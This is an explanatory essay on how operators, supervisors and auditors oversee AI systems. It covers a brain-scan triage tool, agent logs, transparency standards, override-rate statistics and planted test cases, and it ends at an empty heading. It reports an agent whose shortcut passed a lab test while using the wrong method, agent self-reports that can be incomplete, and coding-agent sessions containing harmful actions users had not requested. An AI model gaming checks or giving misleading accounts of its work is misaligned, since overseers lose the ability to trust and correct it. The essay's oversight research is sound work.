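# Operators, supervisors and auditors of AI systems: what each must see, and what must be recorded

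## Who operates, who supervises and who audits an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. One person rarely does all of this. A doctor who checks one AI reading of a scan does not see the other results from that week, and a reviewer who arrives six months later was not involved in any of them. Organisations therefore divide the work, commonly among operators, supervisors and auditors, though their job titles vary.

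An operator works with the system on individual cases while they are still open, and can accept, change or stop each output. A supervisor is responsible for many cases and several operators. Supervisors review days, weeks or months of work, and can change the score at which the system raises an alarm, the staffing of a shift, the kinds of case the system may handle, or whether it runs at all. These changes apply to future cases. An auditor is independent of the people who run the system, and checks afterwards, from evidence, whether the system's decisions met stated rules. The auditor reports a finding, which other people usually have to act on.

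These roles form an oversight chain, in which each level checks the one below and passes problems upward. An override is when an operator rejects or changes an AI output, and an escalation is when anyone hands a case or a problem to a higher level.

### A tool that reads head scans

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain. The tool analyses the X-ray slices that make up a patient's head CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. It can also move suspicious scans up the queue and draft text for the report. A missed bleed may delay surgery, and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. The tool is less reliable on some scans, for instance when the patient moved, had earlier brain surgery, or was scanned on a machine unlike those in the training data.

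The operator here is the radiologist, the doctor who specialises in reading medical images. They look at the same slices, weigh the tool's flag against the patient's history and earlier scans, and sign the report. If the tool has marked a harmless calcification as a bleed, the radiologist ignores the flag. This work concerns one patient and happens during the shift.

In this hospital, a clinical safety officer, a radiology governance committee and the clinical lead share the supervisor's role. The officer typically checks dashboards every week or month, and again after an incident or a software update. The dashboards summarise false alarms and missed findings across many patients. The power to act on what the officer finds lies partly with the committee, which can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and partly with the clinical lead, who can suspend it for particular conditions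 and report the fault to the vendor.

The compliance officer's role is closest to the auditor's. Compliance officers review incident notifications, audit findings and signs that the hospital has used the tool outside its approved purpose. They judge these against formal requirements, regardless of what local doctors prefer, either on a schedule or after a serious incident. It is less clear whether compliance officers are independent enough to count as auditors, a question the corporate model of oversight helps to answer.

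### Two layers and a loop

Gaube and 19 co-authors developed their framework from a week-long seminar in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. They divide the hospital's arrangements into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the job (finding the bleed), the AI system, the people who use it, and the protocols and rules around them. The oversight layer surrounds it and has matching parts: the job of reducing risk, the people assigned to that job, their time and reporting lines, and any software that helps them, such as a program that flags possible misdiagnoses.

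One part of each layer is optional. Oversight can work without special software, and the task can be done without people. Gaube and colleagues note that fully automated triage of scans might involve almost no human work. A hospital that worked this way would have no operator in the ordinary sense and would depend entirely on the supervisor and the auditor.

Gaube and colleagues then split the oversight layer into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight means halting, changing or overriding single outputs before harm occurs. Systemic oversight means watching many cases in order to retrain or redesign the AI system, or to change the task, the staff's training or the organisation around it. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. These correspond roughly to the roles of operator, supervisor and auditor. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring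 "in real-time", but in their radiology example it consists of periodic audits and responses to incidents, which is closer to an auditor's work.

In every layer people go through the same loop. They monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, and intervene; the intervention changes the task, and they monitor again. What differs is the speed and the size of the thing they can change. Suppose a software update leaves the scan tool prone to miss small bleeds:

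- The radiologist sees a bleed on a scan that the tool passed as clear, judges that the patient is in danger, overrides the output and calls the neurosurgeon. The loop closes in minutes. The radiologist also reports the discrepancy, which is an escalation.
- The safety officer finds at the monthly review that overrides have clustered since the date of the update. The officer has to work out whether this is chance or a real loss of accuracy, and how many patients it could affect. The clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected patients.
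- The compliance officer receives the incident report and asks whether the updated version was still within the tool's approval, and whether the hospital notified the authorities as the rules require. The answer may be an order to withdraw the tool, or a finding that everyone acted properly and the tool failed anyway.

One person may hold more than one role in this loop. The radiologist uses the tool in the task layer and oversees it in the real-time layer. In another of the paper's cases, a person with type 1 diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump is the patient, the user and the main real-time overseer. In air traffic control, shift supervisors work in both the real-time and the systemic layer, because they watch the load on several controllers during the shift and also look for errors that recur across sectors. The only pairing the definitions rule out is an operator or supervisor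 who also audits the same decisions.

Sharing a role between people carries its own risk. When members of the group filled in their template for an AI system that scores job interviews, they found two formally designated overseers, each of whom could assume that the other was checking. This is a useful result for a paper exercise, but the evidence supports little beyond it. Sub-teams of co-authors wrote the four worked cases. The cases show that the framework can describe quite different workplaces, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether a hospital organised this way catches more errors.

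Other writers define "oversight" differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during use, and mostly apply "oversight" to later review and governance. They would call the radiologist's override control and the auditor's review oversight. By contrast, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out in a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that human oversight under the EU AI Act has to take place while the system is in use, by someone able to stop it or override its output. An audit months later would not meet that requirement. A hospital that promises "human oversight" may therefore mean a radiologist supervising the system during use, a later review, or both, and it is worth asking which.

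### The three lines of corporate control

Companies divided up this kind of checking long before they bought AI systems. The best-known scheme is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who audit their own organisations. In its position paper, the IIA assigns the first line to the managers and staff who deliver the product or service and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance, security and quality, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two work and answers to the board.

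The IIA replaced the older paper in July 2026 with a new version, listed among its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged.

It is tempting to match operator, supervisor and auditor to lines one, two and three. The hospital shows why the match is loose.

| Person | Role | Layer in the oversight framework | Line in the corporate model |
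|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Operator | Task layer and real-time | First |
| Clinical lead, who can suspend the tool | Supervisor | Systemic | First |
| Clinical safety officer | Supervisor | Systemic | Second |
| Compliance officer | Auditor of the radiology department only | Compliance | Second |
| Internal auditor | Auditor | Compliance | Third |
| Regulator or accreditation body | Auditor from outside | Compliance | Outside the three lines |

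The supervisor's role spans two lines, because the clinical lead runs the service and the safety officer advises on its risks. The more serious mismatch is that Gaube and colleagues place compliance officers in the same layer as regulators and accreditation bodies, as though all of them were equally independent of the hospital. In the older paper, the IIA counted compliance as second-line work and wrote that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

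How much this matters depends on whose conduct is in question. A compliance officer has no part in reading scans or tuning the tool, and so can fairly judge whether the radiology department followed its rules. But if the safety officer warned of missed bleeds and senior managers kept the tool running to save money, the compliance officer would be investigating their own bosses. That case needs an internal auditor who reports to the board, or someone from outside. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues ask for a clear separation between compliance and operational roles, but this is a weaker condition than separation from management.

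The two schemes also differ on what the last checker may do. In the oversight framework, people in the compliance layer can order a tool's retraining or restrict its use. Internal auditors, by contrast, stay out of management decisions to keep their independence, and they decline to give assurance on anything for which they are, or recently were, responsible. If the hospital's compliance officer orders a retraining in spring and then checks in autumn whether the retrained tool's decisions were proper, the officer is reviewing the results of their own order. Under the 2026 statement, a head of internal audit who takes on second-line duties still needs safeguards for the audit function's independence.

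In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Norman Marks objects that the three lines model now defines the second line so widely that information security and finance belong to both of the first two lines. He also doubts that the model changes any decision a board would take. His objection has force for AI, where the engineers who monitor a system are often the ones who adjust it, but it concerns the border between the first and second lines. The border that matters to an auditor is the one around everybody who can change the system or who answers for its results, and the three lines model still defines that border clearly.

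### Words with more than one meaning

"Operator" causes the most confusion, because two widely read documents use it for organisations. One, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), is Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave. It distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build on its API (the interface other software uses to call the model), and the end users. If a software firm built a radiology assistant on Claude, the firm would be the operator and a radiologist using it would be an end user.

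The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "operator" more broadly still, covering providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of professional activity. The hospital is therefore a deployer and an operator under the Act, but its staff radiologist ordinarily is neither. *Actors*, an overview by the Austrian regulator RTR, adds that "users" and "affected persons" also exist under the Act but do not count among its actors.

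"Supervisor" is also ambiguous. In finance, a supervisor is a public authority that watches over banks or insurers from outside. The AI Act uses the word in the same sense when it refers to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority responsible for AI systems used by the EU's own institutions. If someone at a bank says "the supervisor wants to see the records", meaning the head of the payments team, compliance staff may therefore think the bank is being inspected. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. From here on, an operator is the person working on the case, a supervisor is the person inside the organisation who answers for many cases, and a regulator is a public authority.

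### Agents and the records they leave

The scan tool produces an output and a doctor decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems. The hospital might add an agent that, once the radiologist has signed the report, looks up the neurosurgeon on call, sends a message and books an operating theatre. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It passes information to the AI model, executes the tool calls the model outputs, and returns the results.

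Operators are less able to oversee agents. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight, their main subject, may be infeasible for systems made of several interacting models or agents, and that these systems may need limits built in before deployment. If nobody watched the steps as they happened, anyone checking them later has to rely on what the software recorded.

A log is a time-ordered list of events that software writes while it runs, for example "02:14, message sent to neurosurgery". A trace links the log entries of one run so that a reader can see which step led to which, from the signed report to the booked theatre. A decision record covers a single decision and holds the inputs, the version of the system, the rule applied, the authorisation, the action and the outcome. The 02:14 log entry shows, at best, that a message went out, so an auditor needs the decision record to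 learn who authorised the agent to send it. The harness that runs the agent usually writes the log too, so an auditor's evidence about the agent often comes from that same software.

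## Why is a screen built for the operator not enough for the others?

The radiologist's viewer shows the AI tool's output next to the patient's scans, which suits the decision the radiologist has to make. Gaube and colleagues want software for real-time oversight to add as few clicks as possible, because radiologists' work is hurried and often interrupted. If a hospital gave the safety officer and the auditor logins to the same viewer, they would learn little about what they are responsible for, and making the viewer more polished would not help much.

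### What each role has to find out

What people need to know depends on what they can do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce risk only if they can change the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Knowing enough means knowing that a risk exists and which available action would reduce it. The radiologist cannot retrain the tool, so its error rate on each make of scanner is of little use to them during a night shift. The safety officer can ask for the tool's suspension, but needs that rate to justify the request. An auditor changes nothing directly, so on this view an audit reduces risk only if somebody has to act on its findings.

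The table below lists the evidence each role needs for its actions in the head-scan example. Most of the operator's and supervisor's evidence comes from Gaube and colleagues' worked case. The auditor's column mainly lists what is needed to settle a dispute about one decision.

| | Operator | Supervisor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is this output right, and what should I do about this patient? | Is the tool still accurate enough for every kind of scan, and do the radiologists catch its errors? | Did this decision meet the rules in force on the day? |
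| Unit examined | One open case | A population of cases | One disputed past case |
| Time available | Seconds to minutes, during the shift | A weekly or monthly review, or sooner after an incident or update | Days to weeks, often months after the event |
| Useful evidence | Images, flag, probability, earlier scans, patient history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, missed findings, processing times, incident reports, dates of updates | The inputs and output as they were, the tool's version and approved use, what the radiologist saw and did, who authorised it |
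| Action that follows | Accept, change or stop the output; escalate | Change thresholds, staffing or scope; suspend the tool | Report a finding that others must act on |

Operators and auditors need different designs because they have different amounts of time. Extra detail takes the radiologist minutes to read that the patient may not have, while an auditor can spend a day on one entry and is stuck only if the entry is missing. Auditors also sample past cases to check whether staff generally follow a rule. A single disputed case is a harder test of the records, because other cases can't make up for a gap in the evidence about it.

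### Explanations for different readers

Machine learning researchers Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish an explanation, the information a system provides about the cause of an output, from an interpretation, what a particular reader understands from that information. A heat map over a brain scan may be a good explanation for a radiologist but mean nothing to a lawyer.

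The paper distinguishes six roles. Creators own or build the system. Operators enter the inputs and receive the outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people the decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners test, audit or investigate it. In the paper's loan example, the bank employee who deals with the applicant is an operator, and the senior staff who set the lending rules are the executors. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool, like the radiologist here, is usually both operator and executor.

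The list has no supervisor. The bank's senior staff come closest, but Tomsett and colleagues describe them as people who want to make good decisions, and don't mention them monitoring how thousands of decisions turn out. The paper is a workshop draft that grew out of discussing scenarios, so the omission may not mean much. But it does show how easily supervisors are overlooked when the only roles seem to be using the system and investigating it.

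*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a study of industry practice, found that what people need from an explanation depends on their role in the organisation and on negotiation with colleagues in other roles. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), however, argues that role-based schemes are too coarse and treat roles as more fixed than they are. An auditor with little training in machine learning might still want the case-by-case detail that such schemes reserve for the people who build models.

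The same person may need different information at different times. In *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that compliance staff ordinarily need only a high-level understanding of a system, based on assurances from the product manager. If somebody complains, the same staff need a detailed understanding of how that one decision came about. The columns in the table are therefore best read as sets of questions rather than job titles, and one person may move between them in an afternoon.

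### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' professional body (IEEE, 2022), applies the same idea to autonomous systems in general, including robots, vehicles and medical diagnosis software. It grades transparency separately for users, the general public, the people who certify a system as safe, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft that preceded it. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and each level is a requirement that an assessor can find either present or absent. Their abridged version for robots gives these levels for users and for investigators:

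| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
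| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

None of the levels for users requires a record. A robot that gives a clear spoken answer to "why did you just do that?" meets level 3 for users even if it keeps no copy of the question, the answer or the action. The levels for investigators require a recording device from level 1 onwards. They also build on one another, whereas a designer can offer users the simulation in place of the manual.

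The draft treats the groups as independent, so a high level for one implies nothing about another. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual and no recorder would pass. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading, and that an assessment should list the level for each group. One of their examples is a fictional robot teddy bear. An earlier risk assessment had found that the toy logged no events, which would have made any accident almost impossible to investigate, and parents who read the manual would have had no reason to notice that the log was missing.

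This standard leaves out the supervisor too. In a second worked example, a fictional company designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. The people who run the robot and the facilities managers both count as users and get the same interactive guide. A manager with 30 of these robots would presumably want to know how often they fail and on which wards, but no level on the users' scale includes that information.

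### Why one case at a time hides the error rate

Gaube and colleagues say systemic oversight should find risks that are "not visible at the individual case level". The head-scan tool's weakness on unfamiliar scanners is one such risk, and an example with invented numbers shows how hard it can be to see.

Suppose 20 radiologists each read 50 scans a day, and a tenth of the scans come from one type of scanner. A software update raises the tool's error rate on those scans from 2% to 6%, while the rate on all other scans stays at 2%. In a five-day week, each radiologist reads 25 scans from the affected scanners, and the department reads 500. The standard deviation in the table below shows how much the weekly number of errors on these scans typically varied by chance before the update. If errors occur independently, it is √(np(1 − p)) for n scans and an error rate p.

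| Whose scans | Scans a week | Expected errors before | Expected errors after | Standard deviation | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, affected scanner type | 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| One radiologist, all scans | 250 | 5 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Whole department, affected scanner type | 500 | 10 | 30 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Whole department, all scans | 5,000 | 100 | 120 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

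A radiologist has almost no chance of noticing the change. Before the update, about 40% of radiologists would see at least one error on these scans in a given week (1 − 0.98²⁵), and after it, about 21% would still see none (0.94²⁵). One extra mistake is within normal weekly variation, and it is mixed in with the five errors that the radiologist expects anyway across all scanners. A radiologist would have to tally errors by scanner type for 20 weeks to collect as much evidence as the department has after one week.

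If the safety officer investigates whenever the weekly count for a scanner type reaches 20, the officer will catch this change by the first Friday about 98% of the time. When nothing is wrong, the count for that scanner type would reach 20 by chance about once in six years.

But the officer could miss the problem by looking only at the overall error rate. Across all scans it rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%, or two standard deviations, which a busy reviewer could easily put down to chance. Gaube and colleagues list "aggregation masking clinically meaningful errors" among the ways that supervisors' software can fail. The supervisor needs counts that can be split by scanner, software version and patient group, which is possible only if the software stored those details with every result.

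The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises each error, but in practice the officer counts only overrides and reported discrepancies. If radiologists catch only half of the tool's mistakes, the department's weekly count goes from 5 to 15, which is still a rise of 4.5 standard deviations. Pooling therefore still works well when radiologists miss some errors, as long as the share they miss stays the same. If they have begun to approve outputs without reading the scans, the count can fall while the tool gets worse.

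### What the screen no longer shows

An operator's screen displays the current state of a case, and most of that state changes. Suppose the vendor updates the tool in June, and in September a family asks why nobody acted on their father's bleed in March. The auditor opens the scan in the hospital's viewer, which runs the new version, and sees the bleed highlighted with a probability of 81%. In March, the old version gave a probability of 34%, below the alarm threshold of 50%, and the radiologist saw no highlight. An auditor who relied on the screen would wrongly conclude that the radiologist had ignored a clear warning.

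For this reason, Tomsett and colleagues set stricter conditions for examiners than for operators. The system must store its past decisions and either store their explanations or be able to generate the same ones again. A new explanation that differs from the original is not evidence of what the operator saw. Examiners may also want to ask what the tool would have done if the patient had not moved during the scan. Answering that requires a working copy of the version used in March. Tomsett and colleagues point out that keeping old versions could be very expensive when a model updates itself continuously.

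A partial record may not answer all of an auditor's questions. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* contrasts airliners, whose flight recorders log the data that investigators rely on, with driverless cars that carried only simple event recorders. The data from the cars showed what had gone wrong but not why. In the hospital, a stored copy of the signed report would have the same weakness. It would show that the radiologist reported no bleed in March, but not whether the tool had raised a flag.

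### What a summary leaves out

Operators need summaries, especially when they work with agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a 7,230-word log, far more than anyone asking such a question would want to read.

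But a summary can be correct even when the work behind it is wrong. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used the data from only one fly. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the final figures fell within the permitted margin and the test marked them as correct. The team found the fault only when it went through the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

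The shortcut did no harm to an operator who needed a rough figure that day. A supervisor should worry more, because the next fly might be unusual and the shortcut would then give a wrong answer. An auditor checking whether the laboratory followed its own method would reach the wrong conclusion by relying on the output file, because a correct result is weak evidence that the decision behind it was proper.

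The AI system often writes the summary too. The head-scan tool can draft text for the radiologist's report, and agents commonly finish a job with an account of what they did. Passi and Singh regard such accounts as a poor basis for an audit because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group that drafted the IEEE standard debated whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts the events in context. Any such explanation is the system's own interpretation and may introduce errors or bias that the log does not have. A user will often accept that risk to get a readable answer, but an investigator also needs the underlying log, even if it is tedious to read.

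### When the operator is under review

The operator's screen shows the AI system's output. The supervisor and the auditor also need to know what the operator did with that output, which requires information the operator has no use for. For example, radiologists know whether they looked at every slice of a scan before signing the report, but the signed report looks the same either way. If the report misses a bleed, the auditor has to find out whether the AI tool failed to flag the bleed or the radiologist dismissed the flag, and whether the dismissal was reasonable given what the radiologist could see.

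Asking the operators does not help much. Radiologists' discrepancy reports to the safety officer are valuable, but they cover only the errors that a radiologist noticed and was willing to write down. A radiologist cannot report a bleed they overlooked, and has a reason not to report overriding a correct flag.

Hiring offers an example that involves no AI. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) examined how a municipality recruits for senior positions. Recruiters and the hiring manager score applicants on a rough four-point scale and then meet to agree a shortlist, but nobody formally records the reasons. Brännström and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a hiring manager who lets friends through more easily. On the shortlist, a friend would look exactly like a candidate chosen on merit. The people who know what happened in the meeting are the ones whose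 conduct is in question.

### Would one interface with drill-down be enough?

One could argue that a better interface would solve these problems. It would open on an overview, let users filter by scanner, week or radiologist, and take them in one click from any total to the cases behind it, and from any case to the steps the software took. Everybody could use the same product at the level of detail they needed, and the hospital would pay for one system instead of three. Similarly, Passi and Singh recommend that companies building agents let users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning that led to it.

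This reply largely works for the supervisor. A filter by scanner type would expose the problem in the calculation above. Drill-down may even be better than a separate dashboard of totals, because a safety officer who can open the 30 cases will see whether the tool missed bleeds or only marked harmless calcifications. But the overview and its filters are in effect a separate supervisor's screen under the same login as the radiologist's, so somebody still has to work out what a supervisor needs and build it. People also click when something looks odd, and nothing looked odd in the fruit-fly task. The team found the shortcut because it had set out to review how the agent worked.

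None of the works discussed here tests by experiment how much a role-specific screen would add to a good shared one. Tomsett and colleagues reasoned from scenarios, and Winfield and colleagues illustrated the draft standard with fictional products. Passi and Singh observed a laboratory at work but did not compare interfaces. Gaube and colleagues list choosing the signals for each oversight role as an open challenge. A useful experiment would give two equal groups of safety officers the same month of scan results, one through a shared interface with drill-down and the other through a screen designed for supervisors, and measure how soon each group found a fault like the one in the scanner example. Until someone runs it, a hospital can reasonably prefer a single interface for its operators and supervisors.

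Auditors have a different problem, and the municipality's case shows the limits of drill-down. A company offered the municipality an AI tool that interviews job applicants by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. An external auditing firm assessed the plan before the municipality used the tool. Brännström and colleagues used more than ten hours of interviews with staff and the company to map which information reached whom. They then listed the questions that each role has a legitimate need to ask, and rated each one as answerable, partly answerable or blocked. Two faults accounted for many of the poor ratings.

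The tool's screens did not show whether software or a person had scored an applicant's answers. Software scored most applicants, but the company sent a minority to outside human scorers. The software scores each question separately, while a human scorer's view of one answer can affect how they score the next. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal by an applicant who gave two hostile answers, then 16 very good ones, and received low scores throughout. Either an irritated human scorer or a fault in the software could explain the scores. The official who hears the appeal can open every question, answer and score, but still cannot tell which was the cause.

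The other fault was that the shortlisting meeting left only personal notes and rough scores. For this reason alone, two questions could not be answered before any AI was introduced. The human resources manager could not tell from the records how a decision had been reached, and the appeals official could not tell whether the staff had followed the procedure. If the tool's scores replaced the recruiters' own, both questions would become partly answerable, presumably because the software leaves more of a record than the recruiters did. But the human resources manager could no longer tell which steps in the process handle personal data, because of the undisclosed outside scorers.

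These ratings are the researchers' judgements about a process that had not yet run with the tool in place. They also leave out whether a person would understand the answer, so "answerable" is an upper limit. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm, so at least one author has an interest in the method looking useful. But the difference between the two faults does not depend on the ratings. Better drill-down could repair the fault in the tool, because the information about who had scored each applicant existed but never reached the screen. No interface could repair the fault in the meeting, because there was no information to retrieve.

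After the assessment, the company had to disclose which applicants human scorers had assessed. The municipality introduced routines for logging informal decisions, but these don't help applicants whom the meeting had already turned down.

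## How can a supervisor tell whether operators are really checking?

The safety officer can detect a fault in the head-scan tool from override counts only if radiologists notice the tool's mistakes. A supervisor therefore has to judge both the tool and the people who check it, using numbers that mostly depend on both.

### What the usual measures can mean

Ordinary work produces several measures. The override and escalation rates are the shares of cases that operators override or escalate, and review time is how long they take to decide. Disagreement is how often two operators decide the same case differently. The error rate by type of case counts mistakes that later evidence confirms, such as a follow-up scan, and splits them by scanner or patient group. Each has at least two explanations:

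| Measure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The tool is accurate | Operators approve without checking |
| Short review times | The cases are easy, or the operators are experienced | Operators skim |
| Few escalations | Operators can settle the cases themselves | They do not recognise a hard case, or they fear trouble if they report it |
| Little disagreement | Operators share a clear standard | They all defer to the tool |
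| Few known errors in a type of case | The tool and the operators handle it well | Nobody followed the cases up |

High values are ambiguous too. Frequent overrides may mean that the tool is poor, or that the operators distrust a good one.

A little algebra shows why the override rate cannot settle the matter. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that operators catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake. Then:

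override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Suppose one hospital's tool is wrong on 2% of scans and its radiologists catch 90% of the errors. Another hospital's tool is wrong on 6%, and its radiologists catch 30%. If radiologists at both hospitals also wrongly override the tool 0.2% of the time, both hospitals report an override rate of 2.0%. But in every 1,000 scans, radiologists miss 2 errors at the first hospital and 42 at the second.

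In draft guidance, the Dutch data protection authority recommended counting rejections, but only as a "starting point for further investigation", according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). Changes over time are more informative than a single figure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests looking for review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, or that fail to rise when the work gets more complex. It also suggests tracking whether operators still ask for more information when the stakes go up. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but operators should also get faster with experience, as a radiologist would after a year with the tool.

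Operators can appear to check thoroughly and still miss defects. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. The software blurred each image except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record what each student uncovered. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of images but missed five in the fourth. Students who checked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of every board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. A supervisor who measured only mouse movements and time spent would have concluded that both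 groups were checking equally well.

### Planting cases with known answers

A planted test case is an output that the supervisor already knows to be wrong, mixed in with an operator's ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues call these cases canaries, and the Dutch authority recommends a version called mystery shopping. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a similar practice at airports, where checkpoint software inserts fake threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

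The supervisor knows how many errors were planted, so the share that operators catch is a direct estimate of d. Radiologists would catch about 45 of 50 planted errors in the first hospital above and about 15 of 50 in the second, although the two hospitals have the same override rate.

Suppose a radiologist catches 30 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72% (Wilson's method). With 6 caught out of 10, the interval would be 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use. With 120 out of 200, it would be 53% to 67%. The supervisor can also use the detection rate to estimate how often the tool is wrong. If radiologists correctly override 1.8% of real outputs and catch 60% of errors, the tool is wrong on about 3.0% of scans (1.8 ÷ 0.6), and they miss the errors on the other 1.2%. Allowing only for the uncertainty in the detection rate, the tool's error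 rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.9%.

This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the supervisor plants only large, obvious bleeds, the radiologists will score well and the supervisor will underestimate the number of hidden errors. The supervisor should also include correct outputs with known answers, because somebody who overrides everything would catch every planted error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, so performance depends on false alarms as well as hits.

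Planting cases takes time. In the scanner example, reading 50 planted cases takes each of the 20 radiologists a full day, or 20 working days in all. At five cases a week each, it takes ten weeks to produce an interval for one radiologist. The department as a whole can have an interval after the first week, which yields 100 results. If the radiologists catch 60 of these, the interval is roughly 50% to 69%. Somebody also has to prepare realistic cases, probably from old scans whose outcome is known, and make sure no planted finding leads to treatment or stays in a patient's file.

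Testing also changes the behaviour it measures. People often miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When the tool is wrong on 2% of scans, each radiologist sees only about five real errors a week. Adding five planted errors doubles that number, which may make the radiologist more alert. This is good for patients, but the measured detection rate will then be higher than the rate before testing began.

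A supervisor could instead use a checklist, which takes less work. According to the law firm DLA Piper, one from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) covers whether an organisation has trained operators, escalation procedures, logs, and staff with the authority to override the system. But a hospital could truthfully tick every item even if its radiologists missed most of the tool's errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works, and notes that the tests require considerable expertise.

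### What approval rates hide

Programmers who use coding agents provide the largest body of data on these measures. The agent asks the programmer, who is its operator, for permission before some actions. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Like a low override rate, this figure alone doesn't show whether operators are checking, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

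Anthropic then ran what amounted to a planted test on 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%), refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

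Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also cannot be the main problem, because about five in six testers who saw the command early approved it.

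The study may overstate the problem, because the testers were not protecting their own projects and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check. But Anthropic's review of real sessions had a similar result. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the users who chose each mode.

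Approval rates also leave out people who have turned permission requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them off. Asking people how carefully they check is not much better. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, but one interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all.

The same users who approve 97% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than errors, but the difference shows that people's attention varies with what they are reviewing. A supervisor should therefore compare override rates by type of request before deciding that an operator is careless.

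### When the screen causes the miss

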